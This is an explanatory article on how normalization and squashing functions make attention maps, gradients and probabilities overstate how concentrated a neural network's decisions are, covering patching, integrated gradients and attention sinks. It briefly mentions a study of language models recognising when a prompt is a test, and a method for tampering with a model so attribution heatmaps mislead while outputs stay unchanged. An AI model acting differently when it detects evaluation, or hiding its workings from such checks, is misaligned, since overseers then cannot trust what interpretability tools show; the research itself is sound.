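# How normalization and squashing functions make a neural network's decisions look more concentrated than they are

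## What normalization and squashing do, and what it means for a decision to be concentrated

Normalization and squashing functions rescale numbers as they pass between parts of a neural network. A squashing function, such as the sigmoid, maps any number into a fixed range. A normalization function, such as softmax or layer normalization, rescales each entry of a list relative to the whole list. Engineers use these functions to stabilise training and to turn raw scores into shares and probabilities. The rescaling can also make a decision look more concentrated than it is. A language model can put 90% of its attention on one word and 99% of its probability on one answer even when a great many parts of the network contribute to the result, so these figures don't establish that the word produced the answer or that there was hardly any doubt about it.

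People rely on readings of this kind. *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability* (2021) describes plotting attention weights as a widely used way to interpret models, although researchers have disputed since 2019 whether attention explains a model's internal workings, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Other researchers extract a provisional prediction from every layer (the "logit lens") and treat the layer where the right answer first appears as the point where the model decides. Users take the final probability as a measure of how firm the decision was, which is safe only if stated probabilities match how often the model is right. Anyone who wants to use such readings to correct or monitor a model needs to know whether the part that stands out is the part that produces the decision.

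### The parts of a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, at each token's position. This running vector is the *residual stream*. Every layer reads it, computes something from it and adds the result back, so that after $L$ layers the vector is a plain sum:

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L} (a_k + m_k)$$

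Here $h_0$ encodes the token itself, $a_k$ is the output of layer $k$'s attention module, and $m_k$ is the output of its feed-forward block. Because these terms are added together, it makes sense to ask how much each one contributed.

Attention moves information between positions. Each module contains several *heads* that work in parallel, and each head computes three shorter vectors at every position: a query, a key and a value. To update a token, the head takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of each token it can draw on, and divides by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of entries in each query and key. The results are the *attention scores*. Softmax turns them into *attention weights*, which are positive and add up to one. The head then adds up the value vectors in proportion to the weights, and a final matrix maps the sum back into the residual stream. A token with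 a weight of 0.90 therefore contributes 90% of its value vector, which may be large or close to zero.

The feed-forward block works on one position at a time. It multiplies the residual stream by a matrix, passes each entry of the result through an activation function and multiplies by a second matrix. The entries between the two matrices are the *neurons*. In the original transformer, the activation function set negative numbers to zero, and many older networks used the sigmoid.

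After the last layer, the model normalizes the residual stream once more, multiplies the result by a matrix to get a raw score, or *logit*, for every token in the vocabulary, and applies a softmax to turn the logits into output probabilities. The model also normalizes the input to each attention module and feed-forward block, so these blocks only receive a rescaled copy of the residual stream.

### Softmax, the sigmoid and layer normalization

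For scores $z_1, \dots, z_n$ and a temperature $\tau$, softmax gives option $i$ the share

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the shares, because it multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor, which cancels. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) proves this and also that the shares keep the ranking of the scores. The shares therefore depend only on the differences between scores, and the ratio between two shares grows exponentially with the difference. At a temperature of 1, a lead of 4.5 makes one share about 90 times as large as another. Because the shares must add up to one, an option's share can rise when its own score stays the same and a rival's score falls. For the same reason, an attention head must distribute 100% of its attention among the available tokens even if none of them is useful.

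Temperature stretches or compresses the differences between scores. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that a higher temperature always makes a classifier's output more uncertain without changing the order of the options. The top option gets nearly the whole share when the temperature is close to zero, and all shares become equal at very high temperatures. The $\sqrt{d}$ in an attention head is also a temperature. How uneven the shares look therefore depends partly on the scale of the scores.

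The sigmoid is the two-option case, with scores $x$ and 0:

$$\sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

The sigmoid's slope is $\sigma(x)(1-\sigma(x))$, which is 0.25 at $x = 0$ and about 0.0025 at $x = 6$. Raising the input from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0.50 to 0.88, but raising it by the same amount from 6 to 8 raises the output only from 0.9975 to 0.9997. The curve is just as flat at the other end, where the output is near zero. These flat regions are called *saturation*, and softmax has them too, wherever one share is close to one.

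Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, introduced the third function as a way to steady and speed up training. LayerNorm takes a vector $x$ with $H$ entries, subtracts the mean $\mu$ of the entries and divides by their standard deviation:

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x - \mu}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{H}\sum_i (x_i-\mu)^2 + \epsilon}} + \beta$$

The gain $\gamma$ and bias $\beta$ are learned, $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed a cheaper version, RMSNorm, which leaves out the mean and the bias:

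$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{H}\sum_i x_i^2}}$$

With the gain at one and the bias at zero, LayerNorm maps the vector (1, 2, 3, 6) to roughly (−1.07, −0.53, 0, 1.60), and RMSNorm maps it to roughly (0.28, 0.57, 0.85, 1.70). Multiplying the input by ten also multiplies the divisor by ten, so both outputs stay the same (for LayerNorm, up to the tiny effect of $\epsilon$). *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) describes this geometrically as the output always lying on a fixed ellipsoid, so the input's overall length is lost. Adding a constant to every entry also leaves the output of LayerNorm unchanged, as it does for softmax, but it changes the output of RMSNorm.

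In the residual stream, a contribution's effect on the logits therefore depends on its size relative to everything else in the sum, as well as on its absolute size. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* that an analyst can fold the mean, gain and bias into the neighbouring matrices and then ignore them, but cannot do this with the division, because the divisor changes with every input.

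### Two meanings of "concentrated"

A displayed quantity, such as an attention map, a list of activations or a probability distribution, has *apparent concentration* if most of its total lies on a few items. A decision has *causal concentration* if changing a few items alters the output about as much as changing all of them. Neither kind guarantees the other, so establishing causal concentration requires an experiment that intervenes on the items.

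Apparent concentration has a convenient measure, the *effective number*. For shares $w_1, \dots, w_n$ it is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

It equals 1 when one item holds everything and $n$ when $n$ items share equally. Political scientists use it to count parties, and antitrust authorities use the sum in the denominator to judge how much a few firms dominate a market. *Nonequilibrium Phases of Repulsive Self-Attention* (2026) applies the same sum to attention weights.

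Suppose an attention head puts a weight of 0.90 on one token and 0.01 on each of ten others. The squared weights add up to 0.81 + 10 × 0.0001 = 0.811, so the effective number of tokens is 1/0.811, or about 1.2. The attention map looks as if the head uses only one token, although all eleven contribute. The first token's score is 4.5 higher than each of the others. At a temperature of 2, the same scores give the first token a weight of 0.49 and each of the others 0.05, and the effective number rises to 3.8. If the first token is excluded and the other ten weights are rescaled to add up to 1, the effective number is 10.

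That last step matters in practice because many heads give a large weight to an "attention sink", a token that collects attention whatever its content and is often the first in the text. *Contribution Weights* (2026) uses entropy, another common measure of spread, which is higher when the shares are more even. For the language model LLaMA-8B, the average entropy of the attention weights is 1.21 with the first token included and 2.61 without it, so much of the apparent concentration comes from a single token that may have little to do with the content.

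Causal concentration needs a measured output. Let $M$ be the lead of the right answer's logit over a wrong one's, $M_{-S}$ the lead after an experimenter has disabled a set of components $S$, and $M_{-\text{all}}$ the lead with every candidate component disabled. Then

$$C(S) = \frac{M - M_{-S}}{M - M_{-\text{all}}}$$

is the fraction of the total effect that goes away with $S$. The decision is causally concentrated if some small $S$ brings $C$ close to one.

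Two networks can use twenty heads to produce the same lead of 10 in different ways. In the first, each head adds 0.5, while in the second, one head adds 9.5 and the other nineteen share the remaining 0.5. Disabling the strongest head removes 5% of the lead in the first network and 95% in the second. The outputs don't show this difference, since both networks have the same logits and give the right answer 99.995% of the two answers' combined probability.

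Barez and colleagues define two related scores. *Necessity* is the fraction of performance lost when $S$ is disabled, and *sufficiency* is the fraction that remains when everything except $S$ is disabled. The two scores agree in the additive example, but they differ when components duplicate each other. If either of two heads could do the whole job alone, each has a sufficiency of one and a necessity of zero, and performance drops only if an experimenter disables both. According to the same survey, the sets of components that researchers identify as responsible for a behaviour are rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once, and they typically explain 60–80% of the variance in the behaviour, so causal concentration is a matter of degree.

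### How researchers intervene, and how they estimate

The simplest intervention is *ablation*, which replaces a component's activation with zero or with its average over many texts. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) slightly prefer the average because zero has no special meaning for an activation. Ablation removes everything the component carries, relevant or not. The rest of the network may also compensate (*self-repair*), in which case the component looks less important than it was.

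*Activation patching* is more selective, because it replaces the activation with one from another run. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, the experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations. The experimenter then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in", replaces the output of one feed-forward block with the saved version, and checks how far the logits move from "Rome" towards "Paris". Repeating this for every block shows which ones handle the landmark. The two prompts have the same grammar and the same kind of answer, so patching components that deal only with those features does not move the logits.

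An experimenter who patches in only one direction can miss real contributors. Copying activations from a run with the right answer into a corrupted run (*denoising*) tests whether they are enough to restore the behaviour. Copying corrupted activations into the good run (*noising*) tests whether the behaviour depends on the activations they replace. If the behaviour requires both components A and B, denoising either one alone doesn't restore it, while noising either one breaks it. If A or B alone is enough, denoising either one restores the behaviour, while noising only one doesn't break it.

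So can one who picks the wrong yardstick. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that the choice of metric and of corruption can change which components seem to matter. A common choice is the recovered share of the logit difference, which *Test, then Route* (2026) writes as

$$R = \frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{base}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{donor}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{base}}}$$

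where LD is the logit difference between two answers, "base" is the run that receives the patch and "donor" the run that supplies it. $R$ is 0 if the patch does nothing and 1 if it carries the output all the way over. Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference more than probability or accuracy, because components add to the residual stream and so, apart from the final normalization, to the logits. A component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started.

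Accuracy exaggerates concentration even more. Suppose the wrong answer leads by 0.5, and patching any one of nine heads shifts the gap by 0.45 toward the right answer, while patching a tenth shifts it by 0.55. Only the tenth patch flips the answer, so counting flips makes that head look like the only cause, though its effect is 12% of the total.

Patching every component separately takes a great many runs, and gradients offer a shortcut. *Gradient attribution* computes the derivative of the output with respect to each input or internal activation, that is, how fast the output would change under a very small nudge. One backward pass through the network delivers all the derivatives at once. *Attribution patching* uses them to estimate what a full patch would do. If patching would change an activation from $a$ to $a + \delta$, the true effect and the estimate are

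$$\Delta = M(a + \delta) - M(a), \qquad \hat{\Delta} = \nabla_a M \cdot \delta$$

The estimate assumes that the slope at $a$ stays constant over the whole distance $\delta$, so it will be off when the function is curved. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) traces most of the error to the first curvature term that the estimate leaves out. The errors can be very uneven. In a test on the small language model GPT-2, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found 80% of the total error in four components.

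Linear approximations do badly on squashing functions. *AtP* (2024) reports that attribution patching sometimes misses components that matter, and that saturated attention is one reason. Where the softmax is flat, its slope is a poor guide to the effect of a full-sized change. For patches to queries and keys, *AtP* proposes recomputing the softmax exactly and using gradients only for the steps after it.

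## Saturation: why shared causes look like a single cause or none

Suppose a model chooses between two answers, and ten components each add 0.5 logits to the right answer's lead, or *margin*. The margin is then 5, and the right answer's probability is σ(5) = 0.993. Removing any one component lowers the margin to 4.5 and the probability to 0.989, a loss of 0.004. If an experimenter ablates the ten in turn, restoring each before the next, the results make each component seem to hardly matter. The ten losses add up to 0.043, but removing all ten components at once lowers the probability by 0.493, to 0.5.

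Adding the components one at a time from zero gives a different impression. The first raises the probability from 0.500 to 0.622, a gain of 0.122. The fifth adds 0.043 and the tenth 0.004. The first gain is more than 28 times as large as the last, although the components are identical and would swap gains if they swapped places. The first three account for 64% of the rise, and the effective number of the ten gains is 5.9. Equal contributors can therefore look like a few dominant ones or like no contributors at all, depending only on the order of the experiment.

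### Why gradients vanish for a confident output

Gradients run into the same flat region. The probability $p$ is the sigmoid of the margin $m$, and differentiating it gives

$$\frac{dp}{dm} = \frac{e^{-m}}{(1+e^{-m})^2} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}} \cdot \frac{e^{-m}}{1+e^{-m}} = p(1-p)$$

By the chain rule, the gradient of $p$ with respect to any activation $a$ is $p(1-p)$ times $\partial m/\partial a$. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$, 0.0066 at $p = 0.993$ and 0.0001 at $p = 0.9999$, so a confident output shrinks every gradient, however much the activation contributed. In the example, attribution patching estimates the loss from removing one component as 0.5 × 0.0066 = 0.0033, which is close to the true 0.0043. Its estimate for removing all ten is 0.033, a fifteenth of the true loss.

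With more than two answers, the gradient of answer $c$'s probability is

$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial a} = p_c \sum_{i \neq c} p_i \left(\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial a} - \frac{\partial z_i}{\partial a}\right)$$

where the $z_i$ are the logits. When $p_c$ is close to one, every other $p_i$ is close to zero, and the whole sum vanishes.

In a two-way choice, the factor $p(1-p)$ is the same for every component, so the gradients shrink together and keep their proportions. Saturation inside the network is more misleading because each unit has its own factor, which can change those proportions. For a sigmoid unit, the factor has the same form, with the unit's output in place of $p$. For a tanh unit, which squashes its input into the range from −1 to 1, the factor is the slope $1-h^2$, where $h$ is the unit's output. This slope falls from 1 at an input of 0 to 0.00018 at an input of 5.

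Now suppose the ten components feed a tanh unit, each adding 0.5 to its input, while an eleventh component adds 0.5 to the input of a second tanh unit. Both units add their outputs to the margin. The first unit outputs tanh(5) = 0.9999 and the second tanh(0.5) = 0.46, so the ten components supply 68% of the margin. However, gradient times activation is 0.00009 for each of the ten and 0.39 for the eleventh, so the eleventh receives 99.8% of the total attribution. Ablating one component at a time gives a similar result, lowering the margin by 0.00016 for any of the ten and by 0.46 for the eleventh. Both methods hide the shared cause and make the eleventh component look like the only one. Measuring the margin instead of the probability doesn't help here, because the saturation occurs before the logits.

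### Saturation in trained networks

In *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) looked for this effect in Inception, a 22-layer network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. The network labelled one picture "reflex camera" with a probability of 0.994, but most of the pixels with large gradients lay to the left of the camera or above it. When the researchers blacked out those areas, the probability rose to 0.997, so the gradients had highlighted pixels that were not necessary for the decision.

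The researchers then took thirty random photographs and scaled the brightness of each from black (α = 0) to normal (α = 1). The winning class's probability always levelled off before full brightness, for most images at about α = 0.2. The logits and the activations of intermediate layers levelled off too, so the final softmax was not the only cause. The curves flattened even for images whose final probability was well below one. The extent of the flattening varies between networks. In a network that screens molecules for use as drugs, only about the last tenth of the path was flat.

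A well-trained network may still be saturated, even though saturation slows training. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest that important features have large gradients early in training and lose them once the network has learned the features well. If they are right, a tiny gradient may belong to the feature that the network relies on most.

### Integrated gradients, step by step

Their remedy is to collect gradients along the whole way to the input, including the part where the output still changes. *Integrated gradients* takes four steps:

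1. Choose a baseline $x'$ that stands for "no information", such as a black image or a vector of zeros.
2. Blend the baseline with the actual input $x$, moving from one to the other as α goes from 0 to 1.
3. Compute the gradient of the output $F$ at each blend.
4. Average the gradients, and multiply each feature's average by the distance that the feature has moved.

In symbols, the attribution to feature $i$ is

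$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The attributions add up to $F(x) - F(x')$ by the fundamental theorem of calculus, so at least their total includes the full change in output, despite the flat region.

If the baseline in the ten-component example sets all ten contributions to zero, the margin at a blend of α is 5α. The slope $p(1-p)$ falls from 0.25 at the start to 0.105 at α = 0.4 and 0.0066 at the end, with an average of 0.0987. Each component therefore receives 0.5 × 0.0987 = 0.0493, and the ten add up to the full 0.493 increase in $p$. Averaging a component's gain over every possible order of adding the ten gives the same figure. In the version with tanh units, each of the ten receives 0.10 units of margin and the eleventh receives 0.46. The eleventh correctly has the largest single share, but the ten together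 receive 68% of the total.

A computer replaces the integral with a sum over a limited number of blends. With five equal steps and the gradient taken at the end of each, the ten components total 0.371, which is a quarter too low. Fifty steps give 0.481. Comparing the total with the actual change in output is therefore a quick way to check whether the steps are fine enough. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) uses fifty steps to find the words that lead two of Microsoft's Phi-3 language models to classify a prompt as a test rather than real use.

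Early results for integrated gradients were encouraging. Sundararajan and colleagues examined a language model that gave "than" a probability of 0.53 after "the shareholders claimed more". Integrated gradients assigned 0.66 to "more", partly offset by negative amounts elsewhere, while the plain gradient for "more" was −0.0009. On 150 photographs, blacking out the pixels that integrated gradients ranked highest lowered the score further than blacking out those with the largest plain gradients. In 82 of 100 other photographs, integrated gradients also placed a larger share of its attribution inside a box people had drawn around the object. The researchers point out that neither photograph test is conclusive, because a picture full of black pixels is unlike the training data and an object's surroundings may matter to the network.

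### How well path averages hold up

*Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs* (Hao, 2020) addressed the lack of known right answers by using networks with hand-set weights, so that their workings were known. An LSTM is an older type of network that reads a sequence one item at a time through sigmoid and tanh units. One of Hao's networks counted letters to decide whether a string contained certain pairs in order, such as an "a" with a "b" somewhere after it, and a single parameter $u$ controlled how saturated its counter was. For the string "accb", gradient times input gave every letter a score of zero at $u = 8$, whereas integrated gradients still gave nonzero scores at $u = 64$.

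Hao also removed the highest-scoring letters one by one until no such pair remained. This required removing 47.5% of the string on average with integrated gradients, close to the minimum possible of 42.7%, and 65.7% with gradient times input. Removing letters at random required 96.1%.

But a second network solved the same task by stepping through discrete states, and there integrated gradients needed 94.9%, hardly better than chance. In a third network, which predicted closing brackets, saturation was so strong that every gradient method, including integrated gradients, gave only zeros. An exact integral has to add up to the change in output, so the sampled blends presumably missed a very narrow region where the output switched. Even in the counting network, the heatmaps for $u$ = 8, 16 and 64 differed visibly although the outputs were practically the same.

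Ordinary image classifiers can also produce large pixel attributions on the part of the path where the logit has nearly stopped rising. Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) measured this in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, using 2,500 photographs and three networks. They split each path at the point where the logit had completed 90% of its rise, which for a later version of Inception came at α = 0.28 on average. The rest of the path added only 10% to the total attribution, but its attributions to individual pixels were about 2.5 times as large overall as those from the first part. In the other two networks, they were 1.7 to 1.8 times as large. The total stays small because large positive and negative values cancel, but those values remain visible in the attribution map.

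So a method designed to escape the flat region can still get most of its attributions from that region. Leaving out the flat part made the attributions less sensitive to small changes in the image and improved the ranking of pixels. In the Inception network, the gap between the effects of deleting low-ranked and high-ranked pixels grew from 0.249 to 0.284. Miglani and colleagues advise users to plot the output along the path before they trust the average.

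Researchers have since used the method to find *circuits*, the sets of components and connections that produce a particular behaviour. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of patching each connection from a single gradient. EAP-IG averages the gradients along a path between a corrupted prompt and a clean one. Both *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) and *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026), a paper on correcting facts inside language models, give near-zero gradients as the reason for preferring the average.

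The benchmark *MIB* (2025) supports that preference most clearly when the path blends the model's inputs. EAP-IG then scores higher than EAP in all eleven comparisons, with the smallest gap at 1.05 against 1.00 and the largest at 3.20 against 1.29. When the path blends each layer's activations separately, EAP-IG does worse than EAP in four of the eleven. A straight path can also cross stretches where the gradient is close to zero. *EAP-GP* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reports this over the first and last fifth of the path for a connection in GPT-2. Its method uses the model's own gradients to steer the path instead, and the resulting circuits reproduced the full model's behaviour up to 17.7% better than those of earlier gradient methods.

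Other researchers replace the gradient altogether. *RelP* (2025) uses layer-wise relevance propagation, which redistributes the output back through the network by fixed rules, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) tests RelP on Llama 3.1 as a substitute for integrated gradients. Relevance propagation can also fail under saturation. One of Hao's networks has a counter that should return to zero after a stretch with equal numbers of two letters. Relevance propagation left such stretches blank in 0.2% of strings when the gates were mildly saturated and in 99.8% when they were strongly saturated.

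Integrated gradients' advantage over plain gradients is doubtful for ranking the words of a prompt. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) compared methods on six models from the Llama 3.2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 families, using two datasets for each model. They zeroed out the 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens that a method ranked highest and recorded how far the right word's log-probability fell. Integrated gradients beat gradient times input in three of the twelve cases, twice by only 0.01. It tied in two and lost in seven, by the most on the smallest Gemma model, where it scored 0.69 and gradient times input scored 1.56.

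Normalization may be part of the explanation. If the baseline is a vector of zeros, blending the input with it scales all the word vectors down by the same factor, and the model's first normalization largely undoes that scaling. Most of the change in output could then happen very close to the baseline, between the sampled points. The scaled-down vectors also don't correspond to actual words, so the intermediate inputs are unlike anything in the model's training. Circuit methods that blend two real prompts at least start and end at ordinary inputs.

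Integrated gradients would still have some gaps even if the integration were perfect. Suppose two components have activations $a = b = 1$ and a baseline of zero. The output $ab$ requires both, while for $a + b - ab$ either one is enough. Integrated gradients assigns 0.5 to each component in both cases. Sundararajan and colleagues list this failure to capture interactions among the method's limitations. For the same reason, a component's attribution doesn't predict the effect of removing it. In the ten-component example, each component receives 0.049, but removing one lowers the output by 0.004.

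The result also depends on the baseline. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) describes a path from the baseline to the input that lies entirely in the flat region of an activation function, so every attribution is zero, and counts this as a failure. The problem is the baseline more than the arithmetic, because the output never changes along the path and there is no difference to attribute. Only another baseline can show what the input contributes.

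### Probability, log-probability or logit difference

When the saturation is at the output itself, an easier remedy is to measure the margin. Each of the ten components adds 0.5 to the margin regardless of order, so ablating any one of them removes 10% of it. Log-probability only partly avoids saturation, because its slope with respect to the margin is $1-p$, which is close to one when the right answer is unlikely and close to zero when it is nearly certain.

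The difference matters in patching experiments, where one run usually favours the wrong answer. Suppose a corrupted prompt reverses all ten components, so that each contributes −0.5 and the margin is −5. Patching one component then shifts the margin by 1 out of a total of 10. The three measures express that shift as the following shares of the whole change:

| Measure | Clean activation into corrupted run | Corrupted activation into clean run |
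|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| Log-probability | 19.8% | 0.2% |
| Logit difference | 10% | 10% |

Measured by probability, none of the ten components appears to have much effect in either direction. Measured by log-probability, the same component looks important in one experiment and irrelevant in the other. In a starker example from *Forbidden Facts* (2023), going from 99% to 99.9999% takes 9.22 additional logits but raises log-probability by only 0.01. The paper therefore favours the log-odds, $\log(p/(1-p))$, which equal the logit difference in a two-way choice.

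Zhang and Nanda show how much this can alter a finding about where a model stores facts. They patched groups of five neighbouring feed-forward blocks in GPT-2 XL while it completed factual statements, and compared the effects at the last token of the subject's name with those at its middle tokens. When they corrupted the prompts by swapping the subject, the last token's total effect was 4.33 times as large measured by probability but 1.22 times as large measured by logit difference, so much of the apparent concentration on the last token came from the measure. When they used random noise instead, the ratios were 1.74 by probability and 0.77 by logit difference, so the choice of measure even changed which position appeared to matter more.

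Measuring probability can also hide components that work against the right answer. Zhang and Nanda tested this with sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where GPT-2 should continue with "Mary". Earlier researchers had found two attention heads that lower the right name's score. In the corrupted run, the right name already had a probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that. Using probability, they missed one of the two heads, although both showed up when they measured the logit difference.

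Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference but advise against using it alone, because it can rise when a patch merely breaks the model. If the corrupted run favours the wrong answer, a patch that pushes the model towards random guessing also narrows the gap, which can look like restoring the right answer. They recommend looking at the two answers separately and computing several measures, which takes little extra compute once the model has run. They accept accuracy for confirming that a finished circuit works, but not for finding its parts. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) reports probabilities alongside logits because logit scales differ between models, and because a rise in one answer's logit may only reflect a rise across the whole vocabulary.

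### Logits that change while the output stays the same

That last point is the basis of an objection to explaining logits at all. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, altered the image classifier VGG19 by adding the same amount $t$ to the logit of every class. This amount varied with the input because it was ten times the summed activations in the top left corner of the last pooling layer. Softmax cancels any amount that all logits share, so the output probabilities did not change. But the gradient of each logit now included the gradient of $t$.

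Grad-CAM, a method that turns such gradients into a heatmap, highlighted the top left corner whether the picture showed a football, a maze or a dog. Heatmaps computed from probabilities did not change. Someone could tamper with a public model in this way without changing its answers. Further training would not undo the change, because the training loss doesn't depend on $t$. Lerma and Lucas think something similar could arise by accident.

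Adding an eleventh component to the ten-component example shows how this creates a false single cause. The original ten raise only the right answer's logit, while the eleventh adds 3 to both logits. The eleventh is six times as important as any other component when judged by the right answer's logit, but removing it leaves the probability at 0.993.

The objection applies to single logits but not to logit differences, since adding the same $t$ to both logits cancels out: $(z_c + t) - (z_i + t) = z_c - z_i$. The shift also cancels in probabilities, because the formula for $\partial p_c/\partial a$ above contains the logits only as differences. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) likewise proves that a Grad-CAM heatmap from probabilities is a weighted sum of differences between heatmaps from logits. The weights are products of probabilities, and they vanish when the model is confident.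 Using a logit difference directly removes these weights while still cancelling the shift.

Log-probabilities also cancel $t$. In preliminary tests, *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) found that log-probabilities gave mostly the same heatmaps as probabilities. This is expected for plain gradients, because the two gradients for a given image differ only by the constant factor $1/p_c$.

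For images, the best choice between logits and probabilities also depends on the attribution method. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that integration-based methods did better with logits, while the Grad-CAM family did better with probabilities.

Measuring a logit difference requires choosing a token to compare with the answer. A component that raises the logits of all city names equally has no effect on the difference between "Rome" and "Paris", but a large effect on the difference between "Rome" and "the". Whether it counts as a cause of the answer depends on which comparison the experimenter wants to explain.

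## Why attention piles up on uninformative tokens

Softmax also gives a false impression of concentration inside attention heads. In many large language models, most heads send a large part of their attention to an attention sink, usually the first token, although these heads may add almost nothing to the residual stream. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a sink as a token that receives a lot of attention but carries little information. Besides first tokens, the survey lists punctuation marks, separator markers in older language models such as BERT, and background patches in image models.

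### How a sink forms

Some attention heads perform a task that is needed only occasionally. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes a head in Google's Gemma 7B that becomes active at apostrophes and otherwise attends to the start-of-text marker. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) cites this example. A head in Llama 2 7B has varied attention patterns on computer code but attends to the first token on encyclopedia text.

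When an attention head's function isn't needed, the head should ideally output zero so that it doesn't change the residual stream. Softmax makes this difficult because it forces the attention weights to add up to one. If a head gives 1,000 tokens the same score, it outputs the average of their value vectors, which changes with the text and is usually not zero. But if one token has a value vector close to zero, the head can give nearly all its attention to that token and output almost nothing. To get 99% of the attention when 999 other tokens each have a score of 0, that token needs a score of about 11.5.

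The sink then works like a volume control. If its value vector is zero and its weight is $w_1$, the head's output is

$$\sum_{i} w_i v_i = (1 - w_1) \sum_{i>1} \frac{w_i}{1-w_1}\, v_i$$

The sum on the right is the output that the head would have without the sink, and the factor $1-w_1$ scales it. At a sink weight of 0.99, only 1% of that output remains. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) calls this scaling "implicit gating".

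Training usually settles on the first token because it is always available. A token in a language model can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens, so the first token is the only one that every position can attend to. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, explain how the network recognises it. The first token can attend only to itself, so its attention output is a single value vector. Later tokens get a blend of several vectors that partly cancel each other, which makes the result shorter. If all value vectors have length 1 and the same cosine similarity $\alpha$ to some shared direction, the expected squared length of the blend $c$ is

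$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert c \rVert^2 = \alpha^2 + (1-\alpha^2)\sum_i w_i^2 = \alpha^2 + \frac{1-\alpha^2}{N_{\text{eff}}}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, the squared length is 1 for the first token, whose effective number is 1, and 0.325 for a token that attends equally to ten tokens. The drop is milder in trained models. In the first layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the length of the attention output falls from 0.87 at the first token to 0.59 at the token 64 places later. Feed-forward blocks then amplify the first token's signal into a large vector that points in nearly the same direction for every text, so heads in later layers can easily detect it.

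### Measuring sinks, and training models without them

Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, count a head as having a sink if the first token receives more than 30% of its attention, averaged over all positions. The *sink rate* is the percentage of heads that pass this threshold:

$$\text{sink rate} = \frac{100\%}{LH} \sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{1}\!\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} A^{l,h}_{i,1} > 0.3\right]$$

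Here $L$ is the number of layers, $H$ the number of heads per layer, $T$ the length of the text (64 tokens in their tests) and $A^{l,h}_{i,1}$ the attention weight from position $i$ to the first token. The rate was 77% for GPT-2 XL, 92% for Llama 2 7B and 99% for Llama 3 8B. In Llama 3 8B it was 91% even for random tokens, so a meaningful opening word doesn't explain the effect. Researchers choose the threshold, and the rate tends to fall for longer texts, so figures from different papers are only roughly comparable.

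To find out whether normalization causes sinks, Gu and colleagues trained small models with about 60 million parameters, not counting word embeddings. With softmax attention, the sink rate was 18.18%. They replaced softmax with a sigmoid applied to each score separately. The weights no longer had to add up to one, so a head could give every token a weight near zero, and the sink rate fell to 0.44%. When they kept the sigmoid but divided the weights by their sum, the sink rate rose to 30.24%. The three models predicted text about equally well, with validation losses between 3.70 and 3.74.

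The result held at 1 billion parameters, the largest size tested. The sink rate was 45.11% with softmax and 2.46% with the unnormalized sigmoid, which had a slightly worse loss (3.10 against 3.07). The researchers rescaled the unnormalized models' attention weights after training so that the same definition of a sink applied. The low rates therefore mean that the first token no longer had an outsized share of the attention, not just that all the weights were smaller.

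In another experiment, Gu and colleagues gave each head an extra key that belonged to no token, with a value vector fixed at zero. The sink moved to this key in 73% of heads, and no head still had a sink on the first token. They then made the fixed value vector longer, so that attending to the extra key would add something to the output. In one version of this experiment, at the greatest length, only 1.5% of heads had a sink on the extra key, and 26% had one on the first token again. They conclude that a sink acts as a *key bias*, which stores surplus attention without contributing to the output. The first token's value vectors are unusually small, which also fits this conclusion.

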